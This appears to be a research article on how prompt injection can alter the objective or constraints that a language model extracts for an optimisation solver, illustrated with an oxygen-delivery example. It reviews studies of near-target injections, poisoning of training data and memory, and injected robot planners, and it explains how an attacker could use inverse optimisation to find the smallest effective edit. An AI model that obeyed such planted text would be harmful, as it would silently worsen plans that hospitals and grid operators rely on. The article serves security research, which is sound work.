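# Why optimiser pipelines amplify and hide small adversarial changes to an extracted objective

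## How a written request becomes a problem for an optimiser

Mathematical optimisation is the search for the best of many allowed choices, where the choices, the rules and the meaning of "best" are all expressed as mathematics. Companies use it to route deliveries, schedule factories, run power grids and build investment portfolios. A program called an optimiser, or solver, searches the allowed plans for the one that scores best on a given formula. It works only on formal problems, so somebody has to turn a request such as "get oxygen to the hospitals cheaply, and leave nobody badly short" into variables, formulas and numbers. For decades, that was a job for specialists in operations research, the discipline that applies mathematics to planning.

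Since about 2022, researchers have been using large language models for the translation. These are the programs behind chatbots, and they read and write both ordinary language and code. A user describes the problem in plain words, the language model writes the formal version, and the solver finds the best plan for that version. The solver never receives the request, so it cannot check whether the formal version matches it.

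### A worked example: oxygen for three hospitals

A depot delivers oxygen cylinders to hospitals A, B and C. Each hospital needs a certain number of cylinders, is guaranteed at least half that number, and has a delivery cost per cylinder.

| Hospital | Need | Guaranteed minimum | Delivery cost per cylinder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 | 4 |
| B | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| C | 20 | 10 | 9 |

Every cylinder that a hospital needs and does not get costs 10, a charge that stands for the harm of a shortage. Write $x_A$, $x_B$ and $x_C$ for the numbers delivered and $S$ for the number in stock. The problem is then to minimise

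$$4x_A + 5x_B + 9x_C + 10\,[(40 - x_A) + (30 - x_B) + (20 - x_C)]$$

subject to

$$20 \le x_A \le 40,\quad 15 \le x_B \le 30,\quad 10 \le x_C \le 20,\quad x_A + x_B + x_C \le S.$$

The long formula is the **objective**, the quantity that the solver makes as small or as large as possible. The **sense** is the choice between the two, here "minimise". The numbers 4, 5, 9 and 10 are **weights**, which set how much each quantity counts in the objective. The inequalities are **constraints**, conditions that every allowed plan must meet, and the **feasible region** is the set of all plans that meet them all. The plan (20, 15, 10) is in this region whenever the depot has at least 45 cylinders, but the plan (40, 30, 0) never is, because it gives C less than its minimum.

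This is a **linear program**, an optimisation problem whose objective and constraints use only sums of variables multiplied by fixed numbers. *OptiMind* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft Research project on small language models for this task, gives the general form as minimise $c^\top x$ subject to $Ax \le b$. The list $c$ holds the weights, and $A$ and $b$ hold the constraints. If some variables must also be whole numbers, the problem becomes a mixed-integer linear program. Cylinders come in whole numbers, but the best plans below turn out whole anyway, so a linear program is enough.

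Collecting terms makes the problem solvable by hand. The objective equals

$$900 - 6x_A - 5x_B - x_C.$$

Delivering nothing would cost 900 in shortage charges. Sending a cylinder to A avoids a charge of 10 but costs 4 to deliver, which saves 6. Sending one to B saves 5, and sending one to C saves 1.

On the first day the depot has 90 cylinders, exactly enough to meet the total need. Every delivery saves something, so the best plan is to deliver all of them, (40, 30, 20), at a cost of 40×4 + 30×5 + 20×9 = 490.

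On the second day it has 70 cylinders. The guaranteed minimums take 20 + 15 + 10 = 45, which leaves 25 to allocate. A has the largest saving, 6 per cylinder, so it gets 20 more, which fills its need. The last 5 go to B, and the plan is (40, 20, 10). Deliveries cost 160 + 100 + 90 = 350 and the 20 missing cylinders cost 200, for a total of 550. No other allocation costs less, because moving a cylinder from A to B replaces a saving of 6 with one of 5, and moving one from A or B to C replaces a saving of 6 or 5 with one of 1.

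Hospital C fares worst on the second day, and only its guaranteed minimum keeps it at 10. The minimum is **binding** that day because it changes the best plan. On the first day the same minimum is **slack**, because the best plan would be the same without it.

### From request to plan

The pipeline that carries such a problem from words to a delivery list has seven stages. For the second day they look like this.

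| Stage | Receives | Passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Request and supporting documents | The planner's aim and the records that bear on it | A message, a stock count, a table of needs, a price list, the half-need rule |
| Extraction | All of that text | An objective with its sense, constraints, and numbers |
| Specification | The output of extraction | The complete formal problem above, with $S = 70$ |
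| Solver code | The specification | A program that builds the problem and calls the solver |
| Solver | The program | A status ("optimal"), the cost 550, and the values 40, 20, 10 |
| Plan | The solver's values | A delivery list: 40 to A, 20 to B, 10 to C |
| Plain-language summary | The plan, sometimes with the specification | A paragraph for the person who decides |

Real requests are vaguer than the oxygen one. *Large Language Model Powered Automated Modeling and Optimization of Active Distribution Network* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system for power grids, gives "Minimize tomorrow's operational costs" as a typical message. The constraints behind this request fill several pages of equations. *Opti-Agent-Bench* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that the Alibaba Group built around business requests. In one example, a manager describing a packaging-film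 line mentions, almost as an afterthought, how many metres the inspection team can check per shift. That limit is a second capacity constraint, and a reader who mistakes it for small talk will leave it out.

The numbers are often in separate spreadsheets and data files, and some have to be calculated first. *NLData2Opt* (2026) tests this step with problems whose parameters the model must derive from data tables. The strongest models averaged 0.77 for functional correctness. The separate files also matter to an attacker, because each is another input to the formal problem.

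Extraction, the step in which a language model turns text into an objective, constraints and data, can be divided in different ways. Yang and colleagues split it between two models. An Information Extractor identifies the district, the aim, the available equipment and any extra conditions. A Problem Formulator then builds the mathematics over several rounds, starting with the objective and adding the equipment limits and the physics of power flow in layers. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) describes a stricter split, in which the first pass does no modelling and only produces a typed table of the numbers in the text and the objective's sense (minimise or maximise). Later steps refer to entries in that table, so a reader can trace each number in the finished problem to one line, but any wrong entry is carried through too.

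The result is the specification, which gives the objective, constraints and data completely enough for a solver to run. Two correct specifications of one request can look quite different. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *Right Answers, Costly Models* that valid formulations may use different variables and even have different feasible regions. But a correct and an incorrect formulation of the same problem can also look very similar, as in the example that opens *VeriSimpl* (2026). How closely a specification resembles a known good one is therefore weak evidence of whether it is correct.

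Turning the specification into code is the most mechanical stage, and systems often merge it with extraction. OptiMind, for instance, goes straight from the description to a Python program that builds the problem, calls a commercial solver such as Gurobi and prints the best plan. If the program crashes, the error message usually goes back to the language model for another try. This loop works well for crashes. *OptimAI* (Thind, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 99% of the generated programs ran without error, while the answers were right 88.1% of the time on one benchmark and 82.3% on another. Most of the difference is silent errors, which are mistakes in the specification that don't prevent the program from running or the solver from reporting success.

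The pipeline exists mainly because solvers can do the arithmetic that language models do badly at scale. *OPT-Engine* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with and without a solver on the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. On the hardest instances, DeepSeek-V3.2 found the right answer 2% of the time when it reasoned in text alone and 80% of the time when it wrote the problem down for a solver.

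The last stage is the summary. Fu and colleagues score the written report separately and check it against the code, because the two sometimes differ. *Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) gives the job to a separate "Summarizer Agent". Its system is related to the pipeline but not quite an example of it, because a language model proposes the switching and battery actions itself and a power-flow solver only simulates the results.

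### Where such systems came from, and where they run

The field developed around NL4Opt, a competition at the 2022 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. Its organisers wanted to let people without training use solvers through ordinary language. *Not All Problems Are Best Modeled as MILP* (2026) describes the dataset as 1,101 annotated word problems in linear programming, from six domains including advertising, investment and transport. Contestants had to label each problem's variables, objective and constraints, then write the formulation. According to Thind and colleagues, GPT-3.5, a general-purpose model, later beat the winning entry at both tasks, though it still got constraint coefficients wrong and left variables out.

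OptiMUS followed in 2023. Ali AhmadiTeshnizi, Wenzhi Gao and Madeleine Udell designed it with separate language-model roles for formulating the problem, writing the code and evaluating the result. The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Peran, Hobor and colleagues, 2026) credits OptiMUS with establishing the standard design, in which text is turned into a formulation and then into code, and errors from running the code are fed back into the process. Later work mostly changed how the language model is trained. Some teams trained smaller models on synthetic problems, and others used the solver's output as a reward.

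Some of these systems are in commercial use. Microsoft's OptiGuide answers "what if" questions about supply chains by changing the inputs and rerunning the solver. Peran and colleagues put its accuracy at 93%, and they also list NVIDIA's cuOpt, a routing product, among the deployments. In power dispatch, the system by Yang and colleagues serves operators of local grids with many small generators and batteries. These operators lack the expertise to model the grid themselves, so many of them could not easily check the specification. In aircraft manufacturing, Fu and colleagues report that a locally run model wrote schedules for several robots as mixed-integer programs with 82% modelling accuracy.

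### How often the translation is right

The conversion of a written request into a problem for an optimiser is right more than nine times in ten on textbook problems, but usually wrong on full-size industrial ones. *LLMs as Adaptive Meta-Solvers* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) reports the following single-attempt accuracies, in per cent.

| Model | NL4Opt | IndustryOR | MIPLIB-NL |
|---|---|---|---|
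| GPT-5.5 | 95.5 | 67.0 | 29.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.2 | 64.0 | 39.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.2 | 67.0 | 40.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 95.5 | 63.0 | 28.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 94.7 | 64.0 | 32.3 |

IndustryOR collects 100 problems from various industries. MIPLIB-NL is much harder. Li, Lu and colleagues (2026) created it in *Constructing Industrial-Scale Optimization Modeling Benchmark* by writing plain-language descriptions of 223 real industrial models. Those models can have a million variables and constraints, while problems in older benchmarks often have between 4 and 120. Specialised training only sometimes carries over to this scale. One specialised 32-billion-parameter model in the September comparison scored 98.0% on NL4Opt but 1.4% on MIPLIB-NL. Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained another model of the same size partly on problems with their data in separate files, which raised its MIPLIB-NL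 score from 10.5% to 30.0%, about level with GPT-5.5.

These percentages measure extraction only roughly. The graders compare the final cost with a reference value and accept a relative error below one in a million. They therefore reject a program that captures the request correctly but stops slightly short of the optimum, and they can accept a specification that lacks a slack constraint. The answer keys have also been poor. In the OptiMind project, Zhang and colleagues had optimisation experts review three popular benchmarks and found that 50% of the IndustryOR items needed correction or clarification. Cleaning the three benchmarks raised the same small model's accuracy from 40–60% to 70–90%, so some of the apparent failure on mid-sized problems came from faults in the benchmarks. No comparable correction is on record for MIPLIB-NL, which was built from models that practitioners had already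 validated.

Models seem to have the most trouble with constraints. Chen and colleagues varied one thing at a time and found that harder wording or a changed objective barely hurt accuracy, while one or two simple extra constraints lowered it markedly. The result for constraints is convincing, but the one for objectives is less so, because the change only added a fixed number to the total, which does not alter the best plan. The result is therefore little evidence of whether a model would get a sign or a weight right.

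Other evidence suggests that signs do go wrong. When the OptiMind researchers inspected a model's failures, the recurring ones included swapped signs for inflow and outflow in network problems and missing capacity constraints in production planning. Nobody had tampered with those requests. An attacker who hides instructions in a document that the language model reads (a prompt injection) can aim for the same kinds of mistake on purpose, and three edits to the specification cover most of what there is to aim for:

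- A **flipped sign** reverses the sense, or turns a cost into a gain, so that the solver seeks out what the user wanted to avoid.
- A **dropped constraint** deletes a condition, such as the half-need guarantee, and lets in plans that the user had ruled out.
- A **shifted weight** changes how much one quantity counts, for example the 10 for a missing cylinder or the 9 for a delivery to C.

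## How injected text reaches the extracted objective

An attacker may be able to flip a sign, drop a constraint or shift a weight without touching the solver, by adding a few sentences to something the language model reads. In the oxygen example, the planner supplies only the message, while the supporting documents come from other people's files and databases.

### Instructions and evidence share one channel

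Extraction needs those documents, because the delivery cost of 9 for hospital C appears only in the price list and the guaranteed minimum only in the rule. The model therefore has to let outside text shape the specification, which is also what the attacker wants. If a genuine line in the rule document exempts hospital C from the minimum this week, a correct extractor should act on it, but a forged line can look exactly the same.

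The usual way of calling a language model makes this worse. *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models* (2026) describes an ordinary set-up, in which a single message holds the task instructions, the text of the invoice and the list of fields to fill in. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, write the model's input as

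$$\mathbf{x} = C(\mathbf{x}_{\text{fixed}}, \mathbf{x}_{\text{adv}}).$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_{\text{fixed}}$ is the legitimate part (the developer's instructions, the user's query and the descriptions of available tools), $\mathbf{x}_{\text{adv}}$ is the attacker's text, and $C$ is the step that embeds $\mathbf{x}_{\text{adv}}$ in $\mathbf{x}_{\text{fixed}}$, for instance inside an email. The model receives only the combined text, so some useful evidence is lost. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) points out that hidden text in a PDF is often suspicious because of how it reached the model rather than its wording. Labelling documents as untrusted helps, but a label only records where a number came from, so it can't show whether the number is right.

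### Where an attacker can act

| Place | Access the attacker needs | What false content there can change |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The planner's account, or the system that carries the message | Anything, including the sense |
| Retrieved documents | The right to write or send one document that the system reads | Constraints, and weights such as prices and penalties |
| Data tables | Authorship of a file, or permission to edit it | Needs, stock, costs |
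| Tool results | Control of a value or text field that another program returns | Numbers looked up during the run, such as $S = 70$ |
| Stored examples | Often just the ability to use the system | The way the model formulates later problems |
| Training data | Text on the public web, or a contribution to a training set | Possibly anything, when a trigger appears |

The last column covers only planted text that makes a false statement. If the planted text is an instruction and the model obeys it, it can change any part of the specification from any of these places.

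The user's request is the hardest input for an attacker to reach, but the model treats any text in it as what the user wants. Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026), in *When Prompts Control Robots*, give a compromised task queue and a corrupted call between programs as possible routes. Injecting text through a price list may not require a break-in, because the supplier wrote the list.

An attacker can also exploit the software that converts office files to text. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) describes documents whose converted text differs from what a person sees on screen. In one, an operating limit sits in the page footer, where a reader sees it but a converter that reads only the document body skips it. In an optimiser pipeline, this would drop a constraint without leaving an injected instruction to find.

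Outsiders can often insert text into tool results, which are the replies that other programs send when the language model queries them. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a banking test in which the planted text is the subject line of a small transfer, so an attacker could plant it for about the cost of the transfer.

Some extraction systems save earlier cases and show them to the model as examples for the next one. If a saved case leaves out minimum deliveries, the model could leave them out of later cases too. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) cites an attack called MINJA, which used only ordinary queries to plant entries in an agent's memory with 98.2% success. That rate does not measure how often the planted entries changed a later result.

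Training data is the most remote entry point, but poisoning it can take very little text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, while 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. When the researchers poisoned fine-tuning data (the smaller set used to adapt a finished model), the number of poisoned samples again mattered more than their share of the data. Fine-tuning is probably the more likely route into extraction, since several teams train specialised extraction models on synthetic problems. But Souly and colleagues did not try to make a model flip a sign, which is a subtler behaviour than producing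 gibberish.

### Injections that change structured output

A specification has a fixed form, and one might hope that the form itself offers some protection. Two studies suggest that it offers little.

Arda Akdemir and Joshua Levy, who work at the job site Indeed, found real résumés there with instructions to AI systems in tiny white type. In *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI* (2025), they tested a system that rates a résumé from 0 (no evidence) to 4 on each of an employer's criteria. The software forced every reply into that format. They combined ten planted texts with five OpenAI models, twelve prompt designs and two output formats, for 1,200 experiments of 485 criteria each. They counted an attack as successful if it lowered the share of zeros by a statistically significant amount.

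The success rate ranged from 0.8% for o4-mini to 52.1% for gpt-4.1-mini, and the inflated ratings were all valid. With the best prompt design for each model, four of the five resisted all ten texts. That is encouraging, but the texts were crude. They contained pleas for the candidate, threats to the model or orders to give top marks, whereas a price list with a wrong price contains none of these.

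The second study is closer to an optimiser, because its output is a formal specification that another program enforces. *Text2NGAC* (2026) uses language models to turn written access policies (who may open which record) into a graph of permissions and prohibitions. Habib, Zhang and colleagues added 24 adversarial sentences to the documents of a conference-management system. Some sentences granted a false permission directly, some did so indirectly, and some contained instructions. For 16 of the 24, the system produced the permission the attacker wanted. For 19, it produced a well-formed rule that its own verifier accepts, because the verifier compares the rules with the source text, which includes the injected sentence. With so few sentences, the true rate for the attacker's permission could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 82%.

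On documents with no injected text, the same system got 97.3% to 99.6% of sentences exactly right. This accuracy does not protect against a false permission written in plain words, because a good extractor picks up exactly that sort of sentence. Habib and colleagues also loaded a set of rules from text with no injections into the reference engine of NIST, the US standards agency, and the engine reproduced all 55 access decisions those rules implied. Nobody ran the injected rules, but neither such an engine nor a solver would distinguish them from the others.

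### Near-target injections

Benchmarks for prompt injection have mostly used instructions with no bearing on the task, such as one to put an advertisement in a summary. Current models usually ignore these. Gong and colleagues suspected that models might still accept a planted change that leaves most of the right answer in place. In their example, a user asks for a workshop announcement, and the planted text moves the starting time from 10 a.m. to 11 a.m. They call this near-target prompt injection and define it with two sets. Take a correct answer $y_{\text{ref}}$ to a task $\tau$. Let $\mathcal{N}_{\tau,\epsilon}(y_{\text{ref}})$ be all the answers within distance $\epsilon$ of it, and $\mathcal{D}_\tau$ all the incorrect or harmful ones. The near targets are the answers in both:

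$$\mathcal{T}_{\text{near}} = \mathcal{N}_{\tau,\epsilon}(y_{\text{ref}}) \cap \mathcal{D}_\tau.$$

Their benchmark, NTBench, uses a language model instead of computing the distance. The model receives the task and a correct answer, then writes wrong answers that keep most of the correct one, each with an instruction meant to induce it. Automatic checks discard answers that are actually acceptable. Three experts audited 600 of the remaining wrong answers and confirmed 87% to 98% of them, depending on the type.

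The attacker in NTBench can add one instruction to a document or tool result but cannot alter anything else or see the model's internals. For most of the models, a system message warned that the documents were untrusted. An attack succeeds if the wrong detail appears with the injection and is absent without it. Each sample gets three attempts, each with a different instruction, and one success is enough. The comparison attacks, which use fixed and unrelated targets, also get three attempts.

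The table shows success rates as percentages. The first three numeric columns pool results from all ten language datasets, which cover question answering, summarising, extracting information and completing code. The last column shows results for only one of the extraction datasets.

| Model | Fixed target | Near target, incorrect | Near target, harmful | Near target, incorrect (extraction only) |
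|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 3.2 | 36.7 | 18.4 | 46.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4 | 33.0 | 13.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3 | 9.6 | 4.3 | 7.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4 | 19.2 | 4.1 | 14.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.9 | 35.7 | 12.7 | 38.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 15.5 | 51.3 | 32.8 | 56.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.1 | 36.2 | 14.5 | 39.0 |

Incorrect near targets succeeded 9.3 to 35.8 percentage points more often than fixed ones, and harmful near targets 1.7 to 17.3 points more often. The result for Meta-SecAlign-70B is the most telling, because its developers trained it specifically to resist prompt injection. Its 3.2% success rate for fixed targets understates its vulnerability to near targets. Incorrect near targets also succeeded more often than fixed ones in all 70 model-dataset pairs. For every model, a single near-target attempt succeeded more often than three fixed-target attempts combined.

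The pattern held for agents, which are models that act through tools such as a bank account or a code repository. Attacks with incorrect near targets succeeded in 7.5% to 32.4% of cases on the AgentDojo benchmark and 16.5% to 43.4% on AgentDyn, while attacks with fixed targets succeeded in at most 6.3% on either. The agent comparison is less reliable because the two kinds of attack had different success checks.

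One plausible reason near targets work better is that a planted instruction has a smaller probability gap to close. Gong and colleagues measured the probability a language model assigned to each wrong answer before any attack. The typical gap in log probability between the correct answer and the incorrect near targets was 53% to 74% smaller than the gap for fixed targets. This explanation is not established, because the instructions differed as well as the targets.

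These rates count an attack as successful if any of three attempts works. For an attacker who needs one particular error, the single-attempt rates are more relevant, and they are lower, from 3.7% to 27.1%. However, the researchers fixed all the attacks in advance, and an attacker who adapts to the model can do far better. *SecPO* (2026) reports that the best of three adaptive methods succeeded 94.0% of the time against Meta-SecAlign and 13.3% against a newer defence.

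### Why a wrong specification is a near target

NTBench contains no optimisation problems, so what follows is an inference. All three edits to a specification fit the definition of a near target well. Changing "minimise" to "maximise" in the oxygen problem replaces one word, dropping $10 \le x_C$ removes a few characters, and raising C's delivery cost from 9 to 19 adds one character. The rest of the specification stays correct, and the result still answers the planner's request.

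Some NTBench tasks come close to this. In the banking test, the user asks for a recurring payment of 50.0, and one planted instruction changes it to 51.0 but keeps the payee, the date and the form of the command the same. In a code-completion task, the planted text asks for a line that turns off a security check, which is much like removing a constraint in solver code. On the code dataset, GPT-5.6 Sol went from 0.0% with fixed targets to 56.6% with incorrect near targets.

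A pipeline may also filter out targets that are far from the correct specification. An advertisement in the middle of solver code would probably crash the program and prompt a rewrite, while code with a changed coefficient still runs without an error. An attacker who wants to affect the plan therefore has to aim for a specification close to the correct one.

The three edits are probably not equally easy, though. The planner's request contains the word "cheaply", so an injection in the price list that reverses the objective's sense contradicts the user. A false price or a missing minimum contradicts nothing in the request, which never mentioned either. Planted documents would therefore probably shift weights and drop constraints more readily than they would reverse the sense. Nobody seems to have measured this for optimisation, but an experiment with robots gives some indication.

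### Injections into robot planners

Nagaraja and colleagues attacked LLaMAR, a system in which several language-model modules divide a household task into steps and choose each robot's next action. They ran it 252 times in a simulated kitchen, with GPT-4o-mini as the model. They planted the text either in the task instruction or in the robot's observations, as if the robot had read a notice on the wall.

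In 80 runs with a single robot, the robot achieved the attacker's goal (breaking two objects, or shutting a knife in the microwave) instead of its real task in 55%. It did both in another 12.5%, so a check for task completion would not have detected the attack. It resisted the attack and completed the real task in 7.5%, and achieved neither in the remaining 25%. When the model chose a harmful action, the simulator nearly always carried it out.

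In a test with two robots, the researchers planted text only in the first robot's observations. The second robot misbehaved in all five runs, and in three of five when they repeated the test. Planting text in the second robot's observations never affected the first robot. A single call to the model chose both robots' actions in order, with both sets of observations in view. By analogy, a tampered price list could affect the minimum deliveries if the same call writes both the prices and the minimum deliveries.

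The hint about contradiction comes from a variant in which each robot had its own call. The researchers tried eleven planted texts that conflicted with the second robot's task, once each, and the robot never carried out the harmful action. A twelfth text presented the harmful action as a way to protect the food the robot was moving, and it worked in one of five runs. This evidence is thin, but it agrees with NTBench's finding that injections work better when they seem to serve the task.

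In one contrary result, a false report that the fridge was leaking asked the robot only to put the food somewhere else, a target about as close to the original task as one could design. The robot did neither the original task nor the attacker's version in nine out of ten runs. A solver would not stall like this, because it finds the best allowed plan for the altered problem whenever one exists.

LLaMAR also differs from an optimiser pipeline because its language model does the planning. The study used one small model and five runs for most conditions, so its percentages are rough.

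### The missing end-to-end experiment

Searches of the preprint literature found no experiment that plants text in an optimisation request or its documents, has a language model write the specification, runs the solver and measures how much worse the plan becomes. The nearest work on optimisation, such as the tests by Chen and colleagues, has no attacker. *When Words Change the Model* (2025) added distracting or irrelevant information to well-known constraint problems to test whether language models build the formal version by reasoning or recall it from memory.

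*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026) lists earlier research on agents that hand numerical work to power-grid solvers and, separately, on bad data fed to language models in smart grids. It adds that none of this research corrupts the evidence that both an agent and its safety check rely on.

The case for the attack combines steps that researchers have tested separately. NTBench and Text2NGAC show that planted text changes what language models extract. OptimAI's results suggest that wrong specifications often run without an error, since more of its programs run than give right answers. The effect of a changed specification on the plan follows mathematically. Multiplying the separate rates would not give the rate for the whole attack, because the tests used different tasks and models. A real pipeline may also have a reviewing step that catches some edits, or take in extra documents that let more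 through.

The experiment would be fairly easy to run because textbook problems with known best plans already exist. A researcher could plant one sentence in each problem, run the pipeline, evaluate the returned plan under the original objective, and check whether it breaks any original constraints.

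## A shifted weight: when a small change moves the whole plan

The plan does not change in proportion to the shift in a weight. Some large shifts leave the plan unchanged, while a tiny one can halve the oxygen it allocates to a hospital.

Suppose a planted text lowers the charge for a missing cylinder from 10 to 8 on the depot's first day, when 90 cylinders are in stock. Delivering a cylinder to hospital C still costs 9, which used to be 1 less than the charge for leaving it missing and is now 1 more. The solver therefore cuts C from 20 cylinders to its guaranteed minimum of 10 and leaves A and B unchanged. Deliveries cost 400 and the ten missing cylinders cost 80, for a reported total of 480. That looks better than the original 490, but at the true charge of 10 the new plan costs 500.

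### Corners and thresholds

C's supply drops straight from 20 to 10, rather than to a value in between, because a linear program with a bounded feasible region always has a best plan at one of the region's corners. On this day the region is a box whose sides are the hospitals' minimums and needs, and the stock limit touches it only at the corner where everyone's need is met. If we vary one delivery from any plan inside the box, the cost changes at a constant rate. In at least one direction the cost never rises, so we can change the delivery in that direction until the plan reaches a side. Repeating this for the other two deliveries leads to a corner that costs no more than the starting plan. The same argument applies to other linear programs, though their edges may slant.

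A corner stays optimal as long as no edge leading away from it lowers the cost. If a small change in the weights only makes the cost rise faster or slower along those edges, the plan doesn't change. Once the cost starts to fall along an edge, the best plan moves at least to the far end, because the cost falls at the same rate all the way. For hospital C, this happens when the shortage charge drops below 9, C's delivery cost. At exactly 9, every plan that fills A and B and gives C between 10 and 20 costs the same. The other two thresholds are 5, B's delivery cost, and 4, A's delivery cost.

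| Shortage charge in the specification | Best plan (A, B, C) | Reported cost | Cost at the true charge of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (40, 30, 20) | 490 | 490 |
| 9.1 | (40, 30, 20) | 490 | 490 |
| 8.9 | (40, 30, 10) | 489 | 500 |
| 8 | (40, 30, 10) | 480 | 500 |
| 4.5 | (40, 15, 10) | 437.5 | 575 |
| 1 | (20, 15, 10) | 290 | 695 |

Lowering the weight from 10 to 9.1 doesn't change the plan, but lowering it from 9.1 to 8.9 halves C's supply. The plan doesn't change again between 8.9 and 5.

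Zhang, Amin and Perakis (2026), in *Reduced Cost Influence Functions for Predict-then-Optimize under Noisy Data*, give the general form of these ranges. Write $c$ for the list of weights and $\delta_k$ for the direction of the $k$-th edge leading away from a corner. The **reduced cost** of that edge is

$$s_k = c^\top \delta_k,$$

the change in cost for one step along it. The corner is optimal exactly when no reduced cost is negative. All the weight lists that meet this condition form a cone, which means that multiplying every weight by the same positive number never leads out of it. The distance from $c$ to the $k$-th wall of the cone is $s_k / \lVert \delta_k \rVert$, and the smallest of these distances is the margin by which the weights can change in any combination without changing the plan.

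On the depot's second day, with 70 cylinders, the best plan is (40, 20, 10). The edge with the smallest distance moves cylinders from A to B. Each cylinder moved raises the cost by 1, and the direction (−1, 1, 0) has length $\sqrt{2}$, so the margin is about 0.71. An attacker could reach this wall by raising A's delivery cost by 0.5 and lowering B's by 0.5. But lowering the shortage charge from 10 to 8, which halved C's supply on the first day, doesn't change the second day's plan. It reduces the saving per cylinder equally for all three hospitals, so A still comes before B, and C is already at its minimum. Whether an edit changes the plan therefore depends on the rest of that day's data, which an outside attacker may not know.

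### A limit on the damage

A plan can move a long way without getting much worse. Let $x$ be the best plan under the true weights $c$, and let $y$ be the best plan under the altered weights $c + d$, with the same constraints. Since $y$ is optimal for the altered weights, it costs no more than $x$ under them:

$$(c + d)^\top y \le (c + d)^\top x.$$

Moving the terms in $d$ to the right-hand side gives

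$$c^\top y - c^\top x \le d^\top (x - y).$$

The left side is the **regret**, the extra cost of the new plan under the true weights. It is never negative, because $x$ is the best plan under $c$. The right side multiplies the change in each weight by the change in the matching quantity and adds up the results.

In the first-day example, lowering the shortage charge by 2 adds 2 to the net weight of every delivery, so $d = (2, 2, 2)$. The plans differ by $x - y = (0, 0, 10)$, so the damage can be at most 2 × 10 = 20. The actual damage is 10. No allowed plan that day is more than 45 cylinders short of the best one, so changing the shortage charge by 0.1 could do at most 4.5 of damage, under 1% of the total.

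The bound is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' remark that small changes near a cone's boundary can make the downstream cost jump, because $d$ is the whole difference between the true weights and the ones the solver uses, and the attacker may have contributed only part of it. Suppose the true shortage charge is 20, but the language model has already extracted it as 9.1. The plan is still correct, because 9.1 is above the threshold. If an attacker then lowers 9.1 to 8.9, C loses ten cylinders that are worth 20 each and cost 9 to deliver, so the damage is 110. The bound still holds, at 11.1 × 10 = 111. Extraction errors are common on large problems, so an attacker's small edit may sometimes push an already faulty specification across a threshold.

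### Small in characters or small in value

The bound depends on the numerical size of an edit, but an attacker who wants to stay close to the legitimate text may care more about its size in characters. Moving the decimal point in 10.0 gives 1.00, which keeps the same characters but divides the value by ten. The solver then gives every hospital only its guaranteed minimum, half of what it needs, and reports a cost of 290. The true cost is 695, which is 42% above the original. Here $d$ is 9 for every delivery and the plan changes by 45 cylinders, so the bound is 405, and the actual damage of 205 is within it.

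A large numerical change isn't always harmful, either. Raising C's delivery cost from 9 to 19 more than doubles it, but the plan becomes (40, 30, 10) and the damage is 10, the same as for a delivery cost of 11. C is at its minimum in both cases, so it can't be reduced further.

Whether an optimiser amplifies a small edit therefore depends on which quantities we compare. There is no limit on how far the plan can move relative to the numerical change. For example, a change from 9.01 to 8.99 takes ten cylinders from C. The damage is at most the change in the weights times the distance between the plans. Relative to the number of characters changed, only the constraints limit the movement and the damage.

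A change can also grow before it reaches the weights. Caunhye, Lu and Martin-Barragan (2026), in *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize*, argue that even slight contamination of input data can seriously corrupt predictions, and that the optimiser then amplifies the errors. In their setting, a statistical model predicts costs from observed features. If it multiplies a feature by a large coefficient, a small error in the feature becomes a large error in a cost. They connect this with the "optimizer's curse", the tendency of an optimised plan to perform worse than predicted. The oxygen plan's gap between a reported cost of 480 and a true cost of 500 is the same effect, produced deliberately.

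### The smallest change that produces a given plan

An attacker with a particular plan in mind could work backwards, asking for the smallest change in the weights that would make that plan optimal. Operations researchers call this **inverse optimisation**. Ahuja and Orlin (2001), in *Inverse Optimization*, gave a unified treatment. They start with weights $c$ and an allowed plan $x^0$, and they look for new weights $d^*$ that

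$$\text{minimise } \lVert d^* - c \rVert \quad \text{so that } x^0 \text{ is optimal for } d^*.$$

Ways to measure the size of the change include adding up the changes in all the weights (the $L_1$ norm) and taking the largest single change (the $L_\infty$ norm). Ahuja and Orlin proved that if the original problem is a linear program, the inverse problem is also one under either measure. For shortest-path and assignment problems, the $L_1$ version with all weights counted equally reduces to another problem of the same kind. Finding the smallest effective edit is therefore about as easy as finding the best plan.

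Most applications are harmless. Geophysicists use the method to infer how fast seismic waves travel through rock from their arrival times. Ahuja and Orlin also describe using it to set road tolls. Drivers choose the routes with the lowest travel cost for themselves, which may not minimise the total across all drivers. A planner can calculate the smallest tolls that would lead drivers to choose the routes that do.

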